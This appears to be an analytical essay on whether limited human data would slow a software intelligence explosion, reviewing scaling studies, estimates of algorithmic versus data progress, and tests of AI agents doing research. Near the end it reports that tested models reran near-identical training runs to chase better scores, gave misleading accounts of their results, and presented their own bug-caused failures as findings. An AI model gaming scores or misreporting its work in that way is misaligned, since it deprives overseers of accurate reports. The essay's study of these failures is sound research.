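Experiments on training methods avoid some of this ambiguity. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm from repeating text, which eventually makes a model memorise its examples. They found that a much stronger penalty on large parameter values cuts their measure of this harm by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three training recipes and finds that using the better ones is roughly like multiplying the amount of data by a constant.

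An improvement that multiplies effective data by a constant raises the cap once. Sustained acceleration would take a succession of such improvements, each of them large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports exponents that imply that halving the part of a model's error that comes from limited data takes roughly 18 to 20 times as much effective data.

### Data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

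The most explicit treatment of data in this literature comes from nine economists and AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represent AI research as a network in which each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. In their baseline model, progress sustains its own acceleration if:

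(effect of algorithms on further algorithmic progress) + (effect of capability on algorithmic progress) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

This is the condition derived above, written as a sum whose first term is 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and capability rises in step with algorithms, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.1. If fixed data halves the response of capability to algorithms, the total drops to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, and progress slows.

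Cunningham and colleagues make data an input to capability alongside algorithms and training compute. This does not change the form of the condition, but a data shortage can weaken one of the elasticities. They cite Ho and colleagues' language-model result as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck, since mostly data-augmenting progress would make up for a fixed supply. But they also list dependence on data among the best arguments against acceleration. They think filtering pretraining text probably provides a one-time gain, but that developers might be able to expand and automate the supply of data for later training.

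Their calibration suggests how much a shortage could matter. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. They conclude that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported is too high, but even that gain amounts to only about 9% per point. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

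The 15% threshold is based on how strongly capability has responded to training compute across past models, assuming it responds equally strongly to algorithms. Developers were also adding data over that period, so some of the measured response may have depended on the added data. If half of it did, the threshold with a fixed data supply would be about 31% per point, well above the paper's estimate of the current return.

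But data does not have to stay fixed. In a fuller version of the model, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data, which makes AI more capable. The elasticity of capability to data enters the acceleration condition through this loop. Suppose a 10% rise in capability raises a company's revenue by 5%, and a 10% rise in data raises capability by 2%. The loop then adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, to the total that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

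This calculation assumes that 10% more money buys 10% more new data, which is doubtful where experts are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues also expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so purchased human data might arrive too late to help much during a fast takeoff.

They also consider a case in which only "narrow" capabilities, those that help improve algorithms, accelerate. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might have enough data to accelerate its own research but too little to become equally good at other work. A data shortage would then limit AI's effects on the wider economy without stopping the feedback loop.

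### Slower steps or lower returns

Running short of human data could lengthen every step of the loop by the same proportion, or it could reduce *r*. A proportional slowdown changes only the constant in the research equation, so progress still accelerates if it would have done so otherwise. For example, if each step was already going to be shorter than the last, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer. Davidson predicts this kind of effect in his Forethought post, arguing that the loss of better human examples would handicap each generation of AI by about the same amount.

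The second effect is more serious. Suppose that half of past software gains came from better algorithms and half from better data. If the gains from data stop, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and progress no longer accelerates.

Under Davidson and Houlden's median settings, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If the half of growth that comes from data stops, growth immediately slows to half its speed, and the first doubling takes 22 days. Every later gain must then come from better algorithms, which uses up the easier algorithmic ideas faster, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

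| Scenario | *r* | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data shortage | 1.2 | 95 days | 5 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 1.2 | 142 days | 8 months |
| Data gains stop, with no change in research effort on algorithms | 0.6 | 444 days | 6 years |
| Data gains stop, and researchers move to algorithms | 0.6 | 293 days | 4 years |

These times don't account for the eventual limits on software that Davidson and Houlden include. Even with an *r* below 1, progress can be very fast for a while. Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient, and even in the third scenario they take only about 15 months, because the automated researchers start out so fast.

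The last row assumes that half of the researchers and half of the experiment compute had been going into data, and that the company moves both to algorithms. Algorithms then improve about 1.5 times as fast, and the first doubling takes about 15 days instead of 22. This one-off gain leaves *r* at 0.6, because a larger team working on the same kinds of idea still finds each new idea harder to find than the last.

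Restoring acceleration would require a new source of progress. Data gains contributed 0.6 to the original *r* of 1.2, so a replacement would have to contribute at least 0.4, or two-thirds as much. Training methods that extract more from each example might contribute that much, or AI-generated data might.

Researchers would have a strong incentive to look for such replacements. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a similar problem with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both bring larger gains at larger scale. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which modern language models use. The other was the Chinchilla rule, which led developers to train smaller models on more text. The Chinchilla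 rule would have been of little use to a developer with no more text.

Some future progress may not depend on growing inputs in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large amounts of compute because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work well in small training runs. By the same reasoning, researchers had less reason to look for methods that use little data when they could always get more.

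Davidson accepts that *r* could halve if algorithmic progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, and that this could prevent a software intelligence explosion. He attributes this slowdown to a shortage of compute rather than data, and notes that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. That is a good reason to think that more experiments do not require more data, but it does not apply to improvements that help only when the final model has more data to learn from.

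His argument that a shortage would only slow the steps also depends on the handicap staying constant. At Davidson and Houlden's median settings, the acceleration would be canceled if the handicap grew by only about 3.5% with each doubling. That could happen if each generation of AI found it slightly harder than the last to create data better than its own work. If *r* were 2 or 3, a gradually growing handicap would matter much less.

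Published estimates of *r* are consistent with either outcome. Tadepalli's comparison includes 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Halving any of these puts it below 1. But Eth and Davidson's range extends to 4, and at 4 progress would accelerate even if half of the gains disappeared.

Waiting for people could also set a minimum length for each cycle. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If each cycle had to take at least three months because people were preparing new training tasks, speed would eventually double every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. Ord proves that no process with a minimum cycle time can reach infinity in finite time, however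 large the improvements. A fixed wait for human data would therefore rule out infinite speed in finite time, but growth could still be faster than exponential if each cycle brought a larger proportional gain than the last.

### An elasticity that is hard to measure

Economists have tried to estimate the relevant elasticity for compute, but their results depend heavily on how they set up the calculation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether research labour can replace the compute used for experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible whenever *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits useful research effort however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly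 implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated their model using the number of near-frontier experiments that research compute could run, instead of the amount of compute. Testing an idea near the scale of the latest model takes more compute as models grow, so these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers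 are useless without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions about whether compute would stop an intelligence explosion, depending on which measure is used.

Neither estimate is secure. According to a news report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first version's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

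No comparable estimate exists for human data. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no figures even on how much AI companies spend on it, and they list how capability responds to data among the quantities researchers still need to estimate. They suggest that companies publish their spending, or that researchers reconstruct part of it from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

Studies of pretraining come closest to measuring how well research replaces human data, but they only measure how well compute replaces text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula that converts training beyond a single pass through the data into an equivalent amount of fresh text. It distinguishes training runs limited by compute, data and model size. Such a formula could show when extra compute stops compensating for missing text, but not whether the resulting model could design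 a good experiment.

The standard scaling law cannot settle the matter either, because its form always implies an elasticity below 1. The law adds together two sources of error, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grows. With fixed data, the second remains however large the model becomes. An exponent of about 0.235 for both sources, for example, gives an elasticity of about 0.8. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested the law on 20 combinations of model size and dataset, with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens, or word fragments. The law fitted poorly when data was scarce and compute plentiful, which is the situation that matters here.

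Better spending figures would help, but an estimate for data could easily have the same problem that Whitfill and Wu found with compute, where two ways of measuring it gave elasticities on opposite sides of 1. Researchers could measure data by the hours that experts work or by the number of examples that still improve the newest model. Each useful example tends to take more hours to make as models improve, so a company might buy far more expert work every year without getting more useful examples.

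## How much past software progress came from better data?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion start from the measured trend that developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. Forecasters usually call this algorithmic progress, but they measure it as whatever improvement extra compute does not explain, so it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. The gains from better data might not last. If developers improved their models mainly by selecting the most useful web pages, they will eventually have found most of them, and further sorting will add little.

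Davidson writes in a Forethought post that it is quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured gains came from data quality. He adds that if data becomes much harder to improve once AI does the research, forecasts of an explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as separate drivers of progress, and reports that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of software progress rarely separate the effects of algorithms and data.

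### A trend too fast for algorithms alone

In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate by picking several levels of ability, finding models that reached each level in different years, and comparing how much compute they used. It found yearly reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable, because few models have both known training compute and a comparable score.

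Ho finds his own estimate of tenfold a year hard to reconcile with what has changed inside the models. At that rate, software would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their algorithms do not look that different. He thinks this is because training data got much better and a few algorithms became more valuable as developers used more compute. He gives weight to both explanations but is not sure that either is enough to account for his estimate.

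### Millidge's argument

Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. In August 2025, Millidge argued that a large fraction of so-called algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately.

Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, and it is probably better than Qwen3 at recalling obscure material such as internet forums from 2008, which benchmarks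 don't test.

He also points to spending on data. The suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI developers.

Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison cannot settle the question, because training a model of the same size on more text also takes more compute. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more than in the previous few years. To measure the contributions of data and algorithms separately, he suggested training an older and a newer architecture, each on both older and newer data, with the same compute. He expected data to account for most of the gain.

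In his February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes roughly divides the fall in the cost of training a GPT-2-level model among its causes. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. A small open project called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from a carefully selected set of educational pages. Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to 600, and he says he is no expert on training language models.

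### Old recipes and new data

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful.

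Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget, they varied the model's size to find the best balance between size and amount of training text. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple choice. Researchers usually compare recipes by how well the resulting models predict a fixed body of text, but that would be unfair when the models were trained on different corpora.

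They then converted the scores into compute. If a model needs 12 units of compute to reach some score with the 2019 corpus and one unit with the 2025 corpus, the newer corpus has a multiplier of 12. At the largest budget, they found that six years of improvements gave a multiplier of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

More text probably explains little of the gain from better data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so even the models trained on that 2019 corpus should have had enough text. The later corpora helped because their text was better suited to the tests.

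The gains from data and from the recipe overlap, so data's share depends on which change one counts first. The product of the two multipliers is about 44, but when Patel and Han measured both changes jointly, efficiency rose by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If both multipliers start from the 2019 combination, changing the data first brings a 12-fold gain and leaves a 1.25-fold gain for the recipe, while changing the recipe first brings a 3.7-fold gain and leaves about a fourfold gain for data. Data's share, counted in doublings of efficiency, is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second. Data accounts for at least half the gain either way, but "three times as important as algorithms" would be too precise.

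Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus reproduces 88% of the variation in test scores. But the improvements could be mostly independent in their effects on test scores and still interact in their effects on compute multipliers.

The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, since patents and legal opinions probably do little for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. But an AI that does research needs to understand papers and code, so a corpus could rank low on these tests and still help automate AI research.

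Their largest budget was also about 50 million times smaller than that of frontier pretraining, for which *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations. Patel and Han expect their experiment to understate the value of better recipes at that scale. Much research on models has gone into keeping very large runs stable and fitting them into memory, which a small run does not need. They also expect it to overstate the value of clean data, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text.

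The experiment leaves out synthetic data, expert demonstrations and everything that happens after pretraining. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, so their result applies more to the period when pretraining drove progress than to 2026.

### Gains that grow with compute

The two largest algorithmic changes of the past decade, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for choosing model size, have almost no effect on Patel and Han's result. Every recipe they tested already uses a transformer, and they chose the best model size for every combination, so even the 2019 recipe benefits from the Chinchilla rule.

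*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress it could explain to two changes, the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and his colleagues trained small versions of both networks. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. The Chinchilla rule adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other algorithmic changes they counted together add a factor of 2.6.

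The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, and the two large changes account for 88% of it, counted in doublings. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, which is about 6.5 times as large. Better data could explain some of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Even if data explained the whole gap, it would account for only about 19% of the 22,000-fold gain, again counted in doublings.

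The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and measure different things.

| Estimate | Years | Measure of ability | Gain from data | Other software gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2019 to 2026 | Reasoning and knowledge tests | 8x (a guess) | 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of hardware (guesses) |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | Mostly multiple-choice tests | 12x | 3.7x |
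| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012 to 2023 | Predicting text from one dataset | Up to 3x (from other studies) | 3,360x, mostly from two changes |

The papers agree that since the transformer, ordinary improvements to the training recipe have brought modest gains, at least in small models. They disagree about data partly because they measure progress differently. Training on textbook-like pages can raise a model's exam scores a great deal without making it much better at predicting an average web page.

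The 3,360-fold estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because it extrapolates from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters to compute budgets many thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

If most gains do grow with compute, the historical trend is a poor guide to progress when the number of chips stays constant. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman estimates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training budgets grew. With training held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that slower progress came from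 the switch to transformers. Tillman adds that the effect could also make an explosion more likely, because very large training runs might make a new set of algorithms worthwhile, which automated researchers could then discover.

This evidence led Ho to consider a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, though still possible. Faster software progress implies higher returns to research, but less so if growing compute caused much of that progress. He thinks this objection may apply less to gains from data, and that building better RL environments might even be enough for an explosion. If data played a large role, the trend would therefore be more vulnerable to a shortage of data but perhaps less so to a shortage of compute. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than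 by scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the effect of scale depends on how one measures progress. He guesses that AI companies compare new algorithms with those of a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from scale, and he concludes that scale dependence would probably slow an explosion only slightly. He asks companies to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. Frequent measurement would not separate data from algorithms, because a company that compares this quarter's training set and code with last quarter's still measures both improvements at once.

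Ho earlier found that most gains in language models came from data efficiency, which supports the case for data. He now calls that finding pretty weak evidence, because after small changes to the fitting procedure, most of the gains sometimes appeared to come from better use of parameters instead.

### Filtering helps small models most

Some data improvements become less valuable as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the loosest keeping about half of the text and the strictest about 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

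The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. They could even learn something from documents with their words in random order, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Filtering can still be useful today. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat a standard filtered version only at about 10^30 operations, 2,000 times the frontier estimate they cite. A company with a fixed stock of chips would not reach that point by adding compute, so filtering would probably still help it. But filtering helps less as compute grows, which is another reason not to apply Patel and Han's 12-fold gain to the largest models.

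The results also suggest that developers have not used up the web. One widely used filtered dataset keeps 3.8 trillion of the archive's 240 trillion tokens. Much of the rest is poor text, but a large enough model can learn from it. Doing so takes a lot of compute, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

### A finite stock or a research problem?

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl. Patel and Han describe progress from such selection as drawing on a finite stock, since developers can gain only so much by sorting the same pages. In their experiment, better recipes alone raised efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year. If the gains from data stopped and recipes kept improving at that rate, efficiency would double about every 39 months instead of every 18, and in the research equations that slowdown would push a median *r* of 1.2 below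 1. Pretraining as a whole shows no sign of such a slowdown yet. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sees the same history as good news for automated research. In a debate with Patel on Patel's podcast in August 2026, before the experiment's results came out, he argued that the move from OpenWebText to later corpora such as FineWeb resembles an algorithmic improvement. Researchers worked out which text helps, wrote better software to extract it from web pages, and did a lot of tedious filtering, none of which required paying experts to write more. People also posted more on the internet over those years, but he thinks this mattered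 much less.

An automated researcher could do such work by itself. It could write a new filter, train a small model on the text that passes, compare its scores with those of a model trained on the old selection, and repeat. If human researchers found a 12-fold gain in six years this way, thousands of AI researchers might find the next one much sooner. Patel and Han accept that their findings are compatible with this possibility.

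Greenblatt also thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data, or three-quarters of the total, would not have made a huge difference to AI research and development. In his view, RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because companies learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. Patel objected that it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at programming without human experts. Greenblatt suggested training a current model in two ways, once with today's methods and very little expert data and once with 2024's methods and a large amount of expert data, to see which produces the better AI. He expects today's methods to do quite well, but neither he nor Patel had results to cite.

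Greenblatt's argument about speed is convincing, because AI can practise the skills needed to sort web text and the experiments give clear scores. But if the web contains a limited amount of useful text, faster sorting also uses it up sooner. Curation would then give an explosion an early boost, but later gains would have to come from elsewhere. The past trend cannot show how large the boost would be, because nobody has measured how much the best possible selection would improve on the current one.

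The need for large experiments might also slow the work down. Mohri and colleagues' results imply that the best filter for a small model can be the wrong one for a large model, so an automated researcher that tested only small models could discard text that the final model would have learned from. But they also found that the amount of compute at which unfiltered text starts to outperform filtered text follows a regular pattern as the dataset grows. Patterns like that would let automated researchers use small experiments to choose data for a large model. Where no such pattern holds, they would have to test their choices in large training runs, and the fixed stock of chips would limit how many they could do.

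## Does automating AI research need more human demonstrations?

Automating AI research will probably require some new human data, but nobody knows how much. In late 2026, AI agents can do most of the engineering in a research project, but they are still poor at judging which ideas and results deserve more work. Sceptics blame this weakness on a lack of data showing how people make such judgements. If they are right, a software intelligence explosion can't begin until people have produced that data. Tests of AI's research ability confirm the weakness but don't show whether a lack of data causes it.

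### Skills that leave few records

Sorting web text is a good task for an automated researcher because small training runs quickly show whether a new filter helps. Many other parts of AI research have no such test. The skills Reed lists in Transformer include writing code, which is well documented, and making chips, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't require. His argument therefore depends mostly on the other skills he lists, such as designing experiments, coordinating research and running computing clusters.

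Much of that knowledge, including research taste, is tacit, meaning that people can use it but have trouble putting it into words. Published papers usually present the experiments that worked and rarely mention the ideas the researchers dropped, the odd result that made them suspect a bug, or why they thought the question was worth three months of work. A model that has read every paper has therefore seen many results of good taste but few examples of researchers exercising it.

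AI companies could record their researchers at work, but Reed doubts that this would help quickly. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Even then, he would expect to need months of recordings first, then a failed attempt to train on them, then more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects small delays like these to add up to several years. He also suspects that even a very good automated researcher would be worse at inventing new paradigms.

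McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments, also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods. A screen recording has no instruction or grader, so someone has to work out what the person was trying to do and whether they succeeded. An RL environment has both, but designing its tasks requires experts, who are scarce. McIntyre warns that if companies like his go too fast, "you'll just produce slop".

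Reed's delays add up only if each one has to end before the next begins. A company could work on experiment design, cluster operation and coordination at the same time, and then the slowest skill would determine the total delay. If one round of recording, training and testing took four months and the slowest skill needed four rounds, the delay would be 16 months. A delay of several years would require many more rounds, or skills that a company can only teach in sequence.

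Slow feedback could require more rounds of demonstrations. A programmer often discovers a mistake within minutes, but a researcher may take months to learn that a question was a poor choice. In his Forethought post, Davidson calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. He is discussing jobs outside AI research, but the same arithmetic applies to AI researchers. If each worked alone on three-month projects, the 300 years of recordings would show whether a project was worth doing only about 1,300 times.

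If Patel is right that models need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field, 1,300 is far too few. But human researchers develop good taste after many fewer projects, so 1,300 might be enough for a model that learns as efficiently as people do.

### AI companies as their own data source

AI companies are in a better position to automate AI research than law or banking, because they already employ the experts and own the computers those experts use. Davidson argues that companies will have "unfettered access" to the work they want AI to learn, so they can study where the AI fails and design training to fix those failures. His argument is about the explosion itself, but it also applies to the period before, when human researchers can still help.

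To measure how far it had automated its research, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them under 542 headings at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a news report on Claude's share of the company's research. A company could also build this kind of catalogue from its existing records to find the skills for which it lacks training data.

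Supervising AI agents also produces data as a by-product. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August 2026. If its researchers had overruled one in 100,000 of them, the company would have collected about 10,000 corrections in a month. These corrections could be more useful than demonstrations from outside contractors because they show where the agent went wrong. But a correction only records what the researcher believed, which may also have been wrong.

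AI companies also have plenty of money to spend on data, and Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." Transformer reports that the companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. They also spend tens of billions on compute, some of which is used to generate data (about 20%, by some guesses).

Even so, Davidson accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. He thinks this depends on how well skills learned through RL transfer to other tasks, and he describes transfer so far as fairly limited. If learning to design one kind of experiment made a model better at designing others, developers could train it to do much of AI research with a modest number of environments. If it didn't, they might have to build environments or record demonstrations for most parts of the work.

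Anthropic's 378 detailed headings give a rough idea of how large that job would be. If each heading needed 100 training tasks, and an expert took 20 hours to build and revise each task, the total would be 756,000 hours, or about 400 people working full-time for a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $150 million, which a company that spends billions on data could easily afford. Finding the people would be harder, because they would have to be good AI researchers, and the best candidates would often be those the company least wanted to take off other work.

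Grading could take even more expert time than building the tasks. If a model attempted a task 64 times, producing a research paper each time, and an expert needed a day to judge each paper, grading that one task would take the expert about three months of work.

An automatic grader would remove most of this cost, but AI is not yet a reliable judge of research ideas. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from the research institute Ai2, reports that small changes in how the models were tested could produce very different verdicts. A model trained with such a grader might learn to earn favourable verdicts without getting better at having new ideas.

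### Tests of AI's research ability

AI agents have beaten human experts at several narrow research tasks with a clear score, but the sceptics are more concerned with open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open-ended questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works on tables. Each paper's authors wrote a research question for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

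Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for experiments, and full internet access. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the tests, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

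The agents' early ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the original authors' first approaches. But the agents gave up on the most ambitious ones after testing them on small datasets, some of them artificial or picked by hand. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time and had been told to use what was left.

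The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. This reviewer raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they needed to redesign the experiments.

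Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But their sample is only two papers. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them less open to a different approach.

Epoch AI ran a test with a more objective score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the training that follows pretraining. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (3,000 hours of work on a single AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen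 SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye accounted for this, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this gain by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and both gave misleading accounts of their results.

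Some newer models were probably trained on text about SDPO, but they still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and implementing them are bottlenecks.

Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

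The best score in the next round, in November, was 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have models grade each other's research.

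Letting an agent choose its own research question doesn't solve the problem of taste. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but low on novelty and generality. The kind of research the agent did also depended heavily on the one or two sentences assigning it an area.

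### Anthropic's 26% estimate

Automation looks much further along in Anthropic's own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The estimate uses a scale from Epoch that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI counts as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

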